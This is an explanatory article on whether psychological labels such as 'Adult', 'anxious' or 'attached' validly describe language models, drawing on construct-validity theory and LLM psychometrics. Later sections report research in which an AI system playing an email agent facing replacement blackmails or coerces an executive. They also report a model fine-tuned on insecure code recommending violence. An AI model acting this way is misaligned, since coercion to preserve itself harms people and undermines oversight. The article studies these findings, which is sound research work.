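# Construct validity of psychological descriptions of language models, and the limits of expert agreement

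## What construct validity means and how psychology came to be applied to language models

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score or label as a measure of the intended attribute. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of personality and ability, which cannot be observed directly. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given the same tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and used the tests' vocabulary to report that a model is conscientious, anxious, or securely attached. Whether these reports mean anything is a question of construct validity.

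Suppose several psychotherapists read a few dozen transcripts of a chatbot's conversations with users. All of them know transactional analysis, psychiatrist Eric Berne's theory, which sorts behaviour into three "ego states": Parent (rules and care copied from authority figures), Adult (weighing the facts of the present situation) and Child (feelings and habits left over from childhood). Every therapist says that the chatbot's dominant mode, its most characteristic way of responding, is the Adult. What have they shown?

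The therapists' unanimity shows at least that the transcripts strike trained readers the same way, which is useful to know about the text and its readers. But people who call a chatbot "Adult" usually mean more than that. They expect it to stay factual when a user is furious, for example, or they think that something in the program does the job that the Adult ego state does in a person. How well the therapists' agreement supports these further claims depends partly on what validity is, and psychologists disagree about that.

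### Construct, reliability and validity

A construct is an attribute that researchers infer from behaviour because nobody can observe it directly. In their classic paper *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain the idea with an invented example about proneness to anxiety. Suppose that scores on a test X correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them that they have failed a psychology exam. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two measures rise and fall together. X therefore predicts sweating moderately well, which requires no interpretation. The claim that X measures anxiety proneness is harder to justify, because X might just as well measure academic ambition.

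Cronbach and Meehl then add that X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, .55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt their thinking, and .68 with an established anxiety questionnaire. Average scores are highest among patients with an anxiety diagnosis, followed by patients with reactive depression, people without a diagnosis, and people with a diagnosis of psychopathic personality. X has almost no correlation with social class, vocational aims or values, which makes the ambition explanation hard to maintain. Given these findings, they allow "substantial confidence" that X measures anxiety proneness, provided that the current theory of anxiety accounts for the correlations found and predicts none where there were none.

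The fraternity brothers say how a person strikes them, as the therapists do with the chatbot. The brothers' ratings are one finding among several, and nobody would base the claim on them alone.

Reliability, which is distinct from validity, is the consistency of a measurement across raters, items, occasions or wordings. If students get nearly the same score on X in March and in April, X is reliable across occasions, and it would be just as reliable if it measured ambition. The textbook chapter *Validity in Psychological Tests* states the usual rule that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. It also cites a review by Flake and colleagues (2017), which found that researchers often offer reliability as their only evidence of construct validity. Agreement among the therapists is reliability across raters, and it can be measured with a statistic such as kappa, which corrects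 for chance agreement. A researcher who offers only this agreement as evidence of construct validity is also relying on reliability alone.

### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl wrote their paper after a committee of the American Psychological Association had spent four years deciding what a test's developers should investigate before they publish it. Meehl and a colleague, R. C. Challman, first formulated the idea of construct validity while considering projective techniques, tests such as the Rorschach inkblots in which a clinician interprets the patient's responses. There is no fully trustworthy standard for checking such interpretations, so Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct by the laws in which it occurs. They called the system of laws a nomological network. Some of its laws link observable things to one another, others link constructs to observable things or to other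 constructs, and at least some must involve observable things. Researchers derive a prediction from the network and gather data to test it. If the prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the network may be wrong, or the experiment may have been poor.

For the chatbot, this means writing down what follows from "Adult" before looking at its responses. For instance, an Adult chatbot should ask for missing facts when a user demands a verdict, and it should not scold. The experts also have to mean the same thing by "Adult". Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility, so evidence that convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the other that it does not. Similarly, two therapists with different ideas of the Adult could agree on every transcript and still be making different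 claims.

Cronbach and Meehl also consider expert ratings. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a drawing test show "compulsive rigidity", and compares the dot-counting with psychiatrists' ratings. One psychiatrist has rated a relaxed, easy-going patient as rigid, largely because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl see no reason to treat the blotter as better evidence than the dots. The rating and the test are both imperfect samples of the same range of behaviour, and if they correlate, the proper conclusion is that both reflect some common factor. Cronbach and Meehl are stricter about agreement between judges than many of their successors. They hold that only very high consistency shows that judges are using the same network, and that judges must also be very successful at matching their interpretations to the right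 people to show that the network is dependable.

Expert judgement can still be a reasonable place to start. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted the mercury column partly because it agreed with touch. Once the column proved more regular, and kinetic theory explained why, people stopped treating touch as the standard. Psychologists likewise first valued Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their schoolteachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, a psychologist would ask what was holding the child back or misleading the teachers.

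Cronbach and Meehl also thought that researchers could sometimes estimate validity roughly in numbers. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If creativity is defined as unrelated to knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least .40², or 16 percent, of the reliable variation in its scores does not reflect creativity. If the same test correlates .60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, then .60², or 36 percent, is a tentative lower bound on the share that does. That share would then lie between 36 and 84 percent. Researchers can't set such bounds for the therapists' ratings until they correlate them with other measures.

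Messick (1995) widened the idea in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, defining validity as "an overall evaluative judgment" of how far evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on a score. On this view, validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of test scores, for certain people in a certain setting, rather than to the test itself. By "score" Messick means any summary of regularities in behaviour, explicitly including clinical appraisals and ratings. The therapists' "Adult" is therefore a score and needs the same kinds of support as a questionnaire result.

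Messick describes two ways a score can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the assessment is too narrow. For example, if users in the transcripts only want help with spreadsheets, Parent and Child have little occasion to appear. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the construct affects the score. A chatbot trained to write calm, complete paragraphs might be labeled Adult more often than a rival just because of its prose, which would mislead all the raters in the same direction. Messick also counts consequences as part of validity. If a clinic has distressed patients use the chatbot because experts called it Adult, any harm that comes from a flaw in the assessment counts against its validity, but Messick treats unwelcome results of an accurate score as a problem of social policy.

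*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejects most of this. For a test to be valid for measuring an attribute, it requires only that the attribute exists and that variations in it cause variation in the measurement outcomes. Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), gives the longer argument. Borsboom cannot see how "Test X measures the attitude towards nuclear energy" and "Attitudes do not exist" could both be true. On his reading, the network account allows this, because it requires only that observed correlations match theoretical ones. Psychology's networks are also too loose to identify a specific attribute. If intelligence is defined as whatever goes with more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour, many other attributes fit the definition.

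Borsboom and Messick disagree about what sort of thing validity is. Messick treats it as a judgement, while Borsboom treats it as the property being judged and uses "validation" for the work of finding out whether a test has that property. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, describes the dispute as one between validity as a property of instruments and validity as a property of inferences. They also disagree about whether validity comes in degrees. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, calls validity "a matter of degree, not all or none". Borsboom's thesis rejects this, holding that a test either measures the right attribute or does not, and that how precisely it does so is a separate question. The choice between these views also affects what researchers should study. Borsboom and colleagues want them to focus on the processes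 by which the attribute affects the scores, rather than on its relations with other attributes.

The causal account is the hardest to satisfy for a chatbot. It requires something in the program that varies between models or between conversations, and whose variation makes the text more or less Adult. Agreement among readers, however wide, cannot establish that such a thing exists. Cronbach and Meehl allow a more modest claim. They accept constructs that are little more than inductive summaries of behaviour, as long as these yield predictions about behaviour that nobody has sampled yet. Someone who calls a chatbot "Adult" therefore has to meet Borsboom's two conditions only if they are claiming an inner cause rather than just predicting how it will behave in future conversations.

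### Five sources of evidence, and what experts can supply

Most testers work from *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (AERA, APA and NCME) have published jointly since 1966. The 2014 edition builds on Messick. It treats validity as a property of an interpretation of scores, and testers argue for that validity with evidence from five sources. The table shows how each source applies to the therapists' label.

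| Source of evidence | Question for the "Adult" label | What expert raters can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the transcripts and rating categories cover the behaviour that belongs to the construct? | A good deal, if they start from an explicit definition |
| Response processes | Do the processes behind the responses fit the interpretation? | An account of how they themselves reached the label, but not of how the program produced the text |
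| Internal structure | Do the separate signs of the Adult go together as the theory predicts? | Ratings of each sign, as raw data for a statistical analysis |
| Relations to other variables | Does the label go with other measures and later behaviour as the theory predicts? | One variable, which others then have to match |
| Consequences | What happens when people act on the label? | Forecasts, which records of actual use have to confirm |

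Expert judgement belongs in the first row, where *Validity in Psychological Tests* places it alongside the research literature and feedback from the people who will take the test. The paper adds that agreement percentages or kappa help to organise expert judgements but do not replace the reasoning that ties each item to the construct.

Response processes show why the other rows matter. The same chapter describes how Noble and colleagues (2014) interviewed fifth-grade pupils still learning English about their answers to science questions. Some pupils knew the science but got the answer wrong because the wording led them to answer a different question. Statistics on the answers alone would probably not have revealed this. Interviewing a chatbot cannot provide the same evidence, because its explanation of an answer is more generated text, which somebody would also have to validate.

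The fourth row is easy to misread. Expert ratings can serve as outside evidence for a questionnaire, as the fraternity brothers' ratings did for test X. In the chatbot example, however, the experts' label is the score being validated, so it cannot also be the outside evidence that confirms it.

The Standards, as quoted in the California State Personnel Board's selection manual, also require people who use a test in a way that nobody has validated to justify the new use, with new evidence if necessary. Giving a human personality scale to a language model is clearly a new use. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, likewise concludes that changing the respondent changes what the score could mean.

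Schimmack (2021) argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that even for humans, the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown, because few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify it. According to *Validity in Psychological Tests*, one of his examples is Rosenberg's 1965 self-esteem scale, which is still the most widely used measure of self-esteem. A poor result for a language model may therefore reflect problems with the scale as well as with the model.

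### How a language model produces text

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that define the function.

*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers set these weights in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of books, articles and websites. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, using smaller sets of human-annotated examples and people's feedback on outputs, until the model follows instructions and responds as an assistant. At this stage, many developers aim for something close to the informative, even-tempered manner that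 a therapist might call Adult.

The weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, but the context changes. The context is the prompt, which contains the instructions and questions that the developer and user supply, together with everything in the conversation so far. The context window is the most text the model can process at once. For example, a one-line instruction to play a stern headmaster changes the responses that follow without changing the weights. Chance also affects the responses, because the software often picks the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much repeated answers vary.

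A transcript is evidence about a model together with a prompt, and another prompt might have produced a different "personality". Pre-training data also includes web pages with personality questionnaires and discussions of what anxious or conscientious people are like. Lin points out that a model's answers to a well-known inventory may therefore reflect memorised associations rather than any trait.

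### From intelligence-test programs to LLM psychometrics

Ye and colleagues trace the practice of giving machines psychological tests to the early decades of artificial intelligence. From then through the early 2000s, the aim was for machines to score well. In 1964 Evans published a program that could solve parts of intelligence tests. Critics complained that such systems lacked emotion, and Simon proposed building emotional aspects into the models. In the early 2000s Bringsjord and Schimanski gave the name "psychometric AI" to the larger ambition of building systems that would excel on every established test of mental ability, including tests of literary creativity and mechanical skill.

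Language models can produce an answer to any questionnaire item, so researchers could give them psychological tests. Among the early studies that Lin lists, Miotto and colleagues (2022) reported personality traits in a model, and Kosinski (2024) reported theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. Takemoto (2024) gave GPT models moral dilemmas and found that, much like people, they preferred to save more lives and to save humans over animals. Oh and Demberg (2025) then relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the preferences reversed. The answers were not reliable across wordings, and no expert could have spotted this by reading the original answers.

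By 2025 there was enough work for Ye and colleagues to survey it as a field, which they call LLM psychometrics. The field covers personality, values, morality and attitudes, as well as cognitive topics (biases, social abilities, language and learning). They see limited scientific value in studies that only administer a scale and report the score. In their view, rigorous work also checks measurement properties such as reliability across prompts and measurement invariance (whether a test relates to its construct in the same way in two populations). Psychological assessment of language models has also spread beyond questionnaires to clinical interviews, including a psychiatric assessment of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview.

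To avoid overreach, Ye and colleagues define a construct in a language model as a "synthetic behavioral manifestation", a systematic pattern of responses, without claiming that a genuine psychological state underlies it. This caution is sensible, but if the construct is only the pattern of responses to a test, the test can hardly fail to measure it. Borsboom makes this objection to classical test theory in his thesis, arguing that once psychologists equate a construct with the expected score on a test, every test is valid for its own construct. The definition avoids the problem only where the pattern supports predictions beyond the test, as Cronbach and Meehl required of their inductive summaries.

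Lin keeps the stronger requirement that the attribute exist in the model and affect the score. Anxiety in people presupposes an experience of time, a self that persists and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that current language models have these. Lin proposes developing "computational analogs", constructs that keep the theoretical role of the human original but allow for a different mechanism. A computational analog of the "Adult" would need a definition that doesn't depend on a contrast with a childhood.

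## Stating the claim and choosing its words

Before collecting ratings, researchers have to write down the claim they want the ratings to support. "The chatbot is an Adult" is too vague, because "the chatbot" could refer to several things and "is" could mean anything from "reads like" to "feels like".

### What has the mode

People describing a chatbot could mean its weights, the assistant character developers trained into those weights, a character someone set up with a prompt, or a single conversation.

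The weights are the hardest to describe in psychological terms because the responses they produce depend heavily on the prompt. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which entity would have the mental states if language models had any. They report the philosopher David Chalmers's objection that a model's behaviour varies too much across contexts to fit any coherent character. A claim about the weights works better if it describes a range, such as which modes of behaviour prompts can bring out and how easily.

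Most people who call a chatbot warm or anxious mean the assistant character, which is how the model responds when nobody has told it to be someone else. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that models learn to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. To study this character, testers have to leave out role instructions and record any other instructions in the prompt.

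A character set up by a prompt can be shallower than it looks. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Berczi and Kim on models playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. An ordinary assistant prompted to play Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model in which researchers have induced the character more deeply does not refuse them. Experts who read the ordinary role-play could all correctly call the speaker cruel and still be wrong about which requests the model would refuse.

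The character can also change within a conversation. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues wrote 20 personas for simulated users, five for each of four kinds of conversation, and generated 20 topics for each persona. According to Hryszko's summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (2026), models drifted away from their usual assistant character when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked philosophical questions about the model, but not when users wanted help with code. The latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a measure of how assistant-like the model's internal activity was. Therapists who read only crisis conversations may therefore be rating a different character from therapists who read only coding sessions.

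Some evidence suggests that the character a model shows in a conversation depends on more than the text. A model stores internal results for every earlier token and uses them to produce later ones. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as conscious, and altered the stored results for its own earlier responses without changing the transcript. When they asked the model who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times with the original results and a "language model" all ten times with the altered ones. This small experiment on one model suggests that two conversations with identical transcripts could continue in different characters.

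The hardware is a poor candidate for having a mode, because servers in different states can handle successive parts of one conversation, and one chip can serve many conversations at once. A product may also switch models partway through a conversation, so testers should record which model wrote each response.

Ye and colleagues describe a further choice between treating a model as one individual and treating it as a population of characters. Suppose the therapists label 30 of 40 transcripts Adult and 10 Parent. If the model is one individual, they have observed it 40 times, its dominant mode is Adult, and they need to explain why it was sometimes Parent. If the model is a population and each transcript comes from a different role prompt, three-quarters of the sampled characters are Adult. The split then depends on which roles the testers chose, and is weak evidence of how the model responds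 without a role.

The choice changes what counts as a good result. If a model becomes a stern Parent when prompted to play a headmaster, developers who want one stable character will see a failure, while those who want a model that can represent many kinds of people will see a success. The choice also affects the statistics, because testers who treat each model as one individual need many models to calculate reliability across individuals. Ye and colleagues also describe a compromise, in which testers treat the model as one individual but vary the wording and order of the questions without assigning any roles. They cite work suggesting that the values a model expresses by default and those it expresses when instructed depend on partly different internal components. If so, results for prompted characters may not apply to the default assistant.

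Gathering many independent models is hard. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many of them derive from very few pre-trained ones. A sample of fifty models from that list may therefore include many that are closely related.

### Four things that "this model is anxious" can mean

Suppose a chatbot answers a sum correctly and a user tells it the answer is wrong. The chatbot apologises three times, withdraws the answer and asks whether the user is angry. A psychologist reads the exchange and writes, "This model is anxious."

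As a descriptive claim, this means that the model's text looks anxious to readers. To support it, the psychologist needs a definition of anxious text, other independent raters, and comparison passages, preferably without telling the raters who or what wrote each passage. If the raters agree, the claim is well supported. Evidence about the model's future behaviour or internal workings could not refute it.

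A dispositional claim is that the model will act a certain way across situations. The psychologist might predict that the model will withdraw correct answers under pressure more often than comparable models do, and that it will ask for reassurance when a user says nothing about the quality of its work. The psychologist should write down these predictions first, and must then test them in new conversations with different topics and wordings. Several hundred ratings of the original transcripts can't replace these tests, because they all concern behaviour that has already happened.

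An explanatory claim is that something inside the model, of the kind the label names, produces the behaviour. But the model might apologise only because the people who rated answers during post-training preferred apologetic ones, without having anything inside it that resembles a response to threat. To rule this out, researchers would look for an internal state that appears under different kinds of threat, including threats worded without emotional vocabulary. They would then change that state and check whether apologising, giving in and seeking reassurance all change with it.

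An experiential claim is that the model has the feeling that the label refers to in people. Researchers have no agreed test for this. They would need a theory of consciousness that applies to software and evidence that the model meets the theory's conditions. A model's statement "I feel terrible about this" is weak evidence, because the training data contain many similar sentences written by people.

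A claim about how a language model acts and a claim about what it feels may have different subjects. Beckmann and Butlin report the philosopher Jonathan Birch's view that only two things associated with a language model are plausible candidates for consciousness: a single forward pass, which is the computation behind one token, and the physical implementation of the model. Neither is the assistant character that apologises over a whole conversation. On Birch's view, then, it could be true both that the assistant acts anxious and that something feels anxious, but the thing that feels anxious would not be the assistant.

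### What a human label adds

When clinicians call a person anxious, they usually expect much more than a style of speech. They expect bodily arousal, such as a racing heart or the sweating palms in Cronbach and Meehl's example. They assume that the anxiety developed over the person's life and that it feels unpleasant. They also have a rough idea of which treatments might help and what may happen without them.

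A chatbot has no heart that can race or palms that can sweat, so it cannot show these physical signs of anxiety. While its weights are fixed, its tendency to apologize may stay the same for months, but the developer can then replace it overnight with a model that is not apologetic at all. Whether a chatbot can suffer is the experiential question, and calling it "anxious" assumes without evidence that it can.

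In transactional analysis, the Child comes from a person's early years, and a "life script", an unconscious plan formed in childhood, guides later decisions. Someone who calls a chatbot's response "Child" because it sounds helpless is therefore applying a theory about how people grow up.

Readers can move from a descriptive claim to an experiential one without noticing, because each step changes only a few words. "The answer sounds anxious" becomes "the model is anxious", then "it gave in because it was anxious", and then "that must be awful for it". Researchers do this too. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026) evaluates emotional companion chatbots by drawing on adult attachment theory, which describes how people behave in close relationships. The paper says it focuses on "observable behavioral patterns", such as offering comfort or repeatedly seeking reassurance. But the next paragraph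 describes a model's attachment anxiety as "concerns about rejection, neglect, or relationship instability" and its avoidance as discomfort with intimacy. Unlike requests for reassurance, which a tester can count, concerns and discomfort are inner states.

Sühr and colleagues worry that human-like descriptions lead people to trust models too much. They point to media coverage of models taking the bar exam, and to three lawyers whom a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI. The lawyers trusted the AI too much, but the example doesn't show that exam results were the reason. Sühr and colleagues also cite Cheng and colleagues (2025), who collected the public's metaphors for AI and found them becoming more human-like. That research is about how people talk, and the labels people use may result from their beliefs as well as influence them. To isolate the effect of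 a label, an experimenter could give everyone the same transcript, describe the model as "anxious" to a random half of the readers and as "often apologetic" to the rest, and compare how much each group trusts the model and what they expect it to do.

### Arguments against human labels

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a personality test to a language model with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died. They call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's test score as a measurement of the human trait without first validating the test for language models.

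Their argument has two parts. First, psychologists choose and calibrate a test's questions using a particular group, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and language models don't belong to that group. Second, psychologists arrived at traits such as extraversion by studying creatures with bodies and social lives, and the traits that usefully distinguish language models from one another may be different. Some of those traits may make no sense for people, and some human traits, perhaps including anxiety, may be meaningless for models.

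They also show how easily a score can look human by accident. On a five-point personality questionnaire, average human scores for the five main traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 in one reference sample. A program that answers 5 to every question on a balanced questionnaire would average 3, close to a typical person's score. This is because half the questions are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement counts against the trait, so scoring turns those 5s into 1s. A researcher who then reports that the program has a human-like personality is relying on a result that the scoring method almost guarantees for such a program.

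This is a good argument against reading scores at face value, but "ontological error" is too strong a name for the mistake it identifies. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove language models lack personality. Researchers can only check whether the human model of personality fits a language model's answers, which requires the statistical tests of questionnaire structure that come later in the assessment. The mistake is therefore to assume without evidence that the trait is the same, and such evidence could in principle be found. The heart rate monitor case is different because we already know that the robot has no pulse.

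The argument also needs some adjustment for expert labels, since the therapists never gave the chatbot a calibrated questionnaire. But they learned to recognize the Adult from human clients, so the population problem applies to their training. Staying calm and factual under provocation may be hard for a person, and therefore informative, but a chatbot may simply write that way by default.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) object to literal human labels on different grounds. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, they argue that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, or more precisely as keeping many possible characters open and narrowing them down as the conversation goes on. Human words can describe the character, just as a reader can call Hamlet indecisive without thinking the printed page is indecisive. In their view, the underlying system has no "true authentic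 voice" and no beliefs or goals of its own.

They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits everything it has said. If the user regenerates that response, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. A person who had really thought of an object would not do this. So although "it is thinking of an object" reasonably described the conversation, it was a false explanation of the chatbot's answers.

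The example depends on the set-up. As Shanahan and colleagues note, a chatbot with a hidden internal monologue could write down an object at the start and stick to it, and many current models do write hidden reasoning before they answer. Shanahan and colleagues focus on base models, which have only been pre-trained. Developers have since worked hard to give their assistants one recognisable character, and Beckmann and Butlin think that the role-play account underestimates how much this character matters. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the line between acting for oneself and role-playing it "starts to look a little moot" once the chatbot can send emails. Because a chatbot can threaten someone even if it is role-playing, the role-play account counts mainly against explanatory and experiential claims, and leaves dispositional ones to be tested like any others.

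### Arguments for human labels

The main argument for human labels is that they help people predict what a system will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and asking what it would sensibly do. Someone playing against a chess computer does better by assuming that it wants to protect its queen than by studying its circuits. Some philosophers go further and hold that having beliefs and desires consists only in being predictable in this way.

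Chalmers, more cautiously, describes the language models that people talk to as "quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires" in the abstract for the Simons Foundation's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* seminar. The prefix lets researchers say that a system behaves as if it believed something without settling whether it does. Similarly, a psychologist could call a model "quasi-anxious" to predict its behavior while leaving open whether it suffers.

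The blogger Congdon (2025) objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that this is too permissive, because ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned users' statements back into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them. The objection is fair if a description only has to fit the behaviour, but much weaker if a human description also has to predict more than a simpler one does. ELIZA followed a short list of rules for matching and rearranging words, and anyone who has the list can predict its replies better than someone who thinks it is curious. Nobody has such a list for a current language model, so a human description is useful for predicting its behaviour, although a better non-human description might one day replace it.

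Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about AI assistants in human terms, and they give a reason to expect those terms to work. Models learn from text by and about people, in which traits go together in characteristic ways, so a model that produces one part of a character may well produce the rest. *The persona selection model*, a short version of the argument from their employer, Anthropic, gives examples of human-like behaviour, including expressions of joy after a difficult coding task and of distress when users pressure the model to behave unethically. These examples describe behaviour, and a role-play theorist would accept all of them.

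A finding that Beckmann and Butlin discuss is better evidence. Betley and colleagues trained the model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Afterwards, it recommended violence and expressed hostility to humans in answers unrelated to code, while models trained on secure code did not. We would expect this from the description "it has taken on a malicious character" but not from "it writes insecure code." Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by chance, so it was not a successful prediction from the human term. But the term has been useful since then, because other kinds of narrow training, such as training on bad medical advice, have produced similar broad changes.

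Human terms can also lead to wrong predictions. A person with settled moral views doesn't reverse them when the label "Case 1" is changed to "(A)", but some models did in Oh and Demberg's experiment. A person who is thinking of an object still has the same one in mind a second later, but a model may not. Training on human text may explain why some human patterns carry over to models, but not which ones. A human term is therefore worth keeping where its extra predictions come true, but evidence for one trait doesn't justify using human terms for others.

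### Ego states written into prompts

*Games Agents Play* (Zamojska and Chudziak, 2025) already uses transactional analysis to design agents, which are programs that use a language model to act and respond. Each agent has three parts, called Parent, Adult and Child, and each part has its own prompt and store of memories. All three propose a reply, and a further prompt has the model select the one that best suits the situation and the agent's life script.

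Their test case is a workplace version of "Stupid", a pattern in which one person acts incompetent to get help. They instructed one agent, Jordan, to act helpless and avoid responsibility, and another, Alex, to prove his worth by fixing other people's mistakes. When Alex pointed out an error in a financial report, Jordan said his head was spinning and he wished he were as smart as Alex, and Alex took over. Both agents ran on GPT-4o, so the same model was helpless and domineering in one conversation, and these modes belonged to the characters it was prompted to play.

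In the follow-up experiment, from *On the Role of Contextual Information and Ego States* (Zamojska and Chudziak, 2025), a project lead, Taylor, asks a junior developer, John, about a report he has failed to deliver. Zamojska and Chudziak ran 22 dialogues with memories and 22 without, which gave 88 responses per agent in each condition. With memories, John's Child responses rose from 10 to 15 and Taylor's Parent responses from 8 to 18. The agents often gave Adult responses in both conditions, and Zamojska and Chudziak suspect the office setting is the reason.

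The experiment shows that designers can install modes in GPT-4o and that memories and setting affect which one appears, but it is not evidence that GPT-4o has ego states. A reply was labelled "Child" because it came from the part with the Child prompt, and no rater had to recognise it. The childhood memories are also entries that the researchers wrote into a database. Zamojska and Chudziak mention that language models tend to be rational and solution-oriented by default, which sounds like the Adult, but they had no condition without ego-state prompts to test this. To find out whether a mode was there beforehand, researchers would have to remove the prompts and have raters label the responses without knowing which model or prompt produced them. Zamojska and Chudziak suggest using transactional analysis practitioners as judges in future work.

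### An attachment analogy

Hryszko's paper applies a human label, disorganised attachment, to language models, but also disclaims it. Psychologists use the term for the mixture of approach and wariness that can result when a child's caregiver is a source of both comfort and fear. Hryszko argues that training puts language models in a similar position, because it rewards them both for pleasing users and for suspecting their motives. In his account, models usually try to appease the user and turn to coercion when appeasement fails.

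He tested this by having four models play Alex, an AI system that manages a company's email. Alex learns from the emails that the chief executive is having an affair and that the company plans to replace Alex with another system. Hryszko added one of three passages to the prompt: neutral facts about the company, a description of colleagues who trust Alex, or a description of colleagues who doubt AI. Each model went through 200 trials with each passage. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with blackmail or other coercion in 41.5 percent of trials with the neutral passage, 19 percent with the trusting one and 37.5 percent with the doubting one. The other three models were coercive in at most 7.5 percent of trials with any passage, too rarely to show a reliable difference.

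Hryszko writes that the attachment analogy is "a metaphor, not a mechanism" and that he does not attribute attachment systems or feelings to models. He also says that training creates a "functional analog", in which a contradictory view of the user determines how the model responds to threats. This explanatory claim requires the model to represent hostile and friendly users differently, and Hryszko acknowledges that nobody has directly observed the representation he proposes.

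The analogy was useful as a metaphor because it gave Hryszko the idea of changing how the prompt describes the relationship, but it has mixed support as an explanation. He predicted that distrust would increase coercion, but Gemini was slightly less coercive with the doubting passage than with the neutral one, and the difference was not significant. The trusting passage had a large effect, but it also stated that the model was not being tested, so trust may not have been the reason. Hryszko himself points out that the analogy is also loose because a child becomes attached to a particular caregiver over many interactions, while a model's training involves a whole class of evaluators.

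### Rewriting the label

The disagreement over human labels is easier to handle if the person making the claim first tries to restate it as observable behaviour, naming the model, the situation and the comparison. "This model is anxious" might become "With no role instructions, this model withdraws correct answers after one objection more often than three similar models do." They then list the predictions they would make from the label but not from the rewritten sentence. The table does this for four labels.

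| Label | Observable behaviour | Predictions lost in the rewriting | Status of those predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | Apologises and withdraws correct answers when users object | It will seek reassurance in other situations; it has bodily arousal; it suffers | The first is testable, the second is false of a chatbot, and the third has no agreed test |
| Adult | Asks for missing facts and does not scold when users are angry | Parent or Child modes will take over under enough pressure; the modes have a childhood origin | The first is testable, and the second does not apply |
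| Disorganised attachment | Gemini 2.5 Pro was less often coercive after a passage about trusting colleagues | Distrust will increase coercion; the model represents hostile and friendly users differently | Hryszko's experiment did not support the first, and the second is untested |
| Malicious | Writes insecure code after training on it | It will give harmful answers on unrelated topics | Betley and colleagues observed this |

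If replacing the label with a plain description loses nothing, the plain description is better, since it makes the same predictions and nobody will mistake it for a diagnosis. If the replacement loses predictions that researchers have confirmed, as with "malicious", the label is justified as a dispositional claim. If the lost predictions are untested, the label is a hypothesis. If they concern a body or a childhood, the author should either drop the word or say that those parts of its meaning don't apply.

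The rewriting takes some care because ordinary verbs can reintroduce the human interpretation. For example, "seeks reassurance" implies that the model needs reassurance, whereas two raters can check "asks whether the user is satisfied" against a transcript without deciding whether the model has that need.

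## Collecting expert judgements and calculating agreement

After defining "Adult" for a chatbot's responses, a researcher has to test whether experts can apply the label consistently. Calculating their agreement takes minutes, but what the result means depends on which transcripts the experts read, what they are told to look for, and whether they talk to one another before labelling.

### From transcripts to independent ratings

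The transcripts should come from the situations that the claim covers, such as conversations with angry users. A random sample shows how often each mode occurs, but it may contain only a handful of Parent or Child responses. Researchers can choose to include more of the rare kinds. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) did this with conversations in which one person comforts another. From each of three collections, it used 10 conversations that earlier readers had placed in the most empathic quarter, 10 from the least empathic quarter and 30 from the middle. Such a sample gives raters clear contrasts, but it is a poor guide to how often each label occurs in ordinary use.

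The sample should also include responses from several models, because researchers can't tell from ratings of one model whether the label fits it better than it fits others. The responses should come from many conversations, since those within the same conversation tend to be similar. A hundred responses from five conversations therefore contain less information than a hundred responses from separate conversations.

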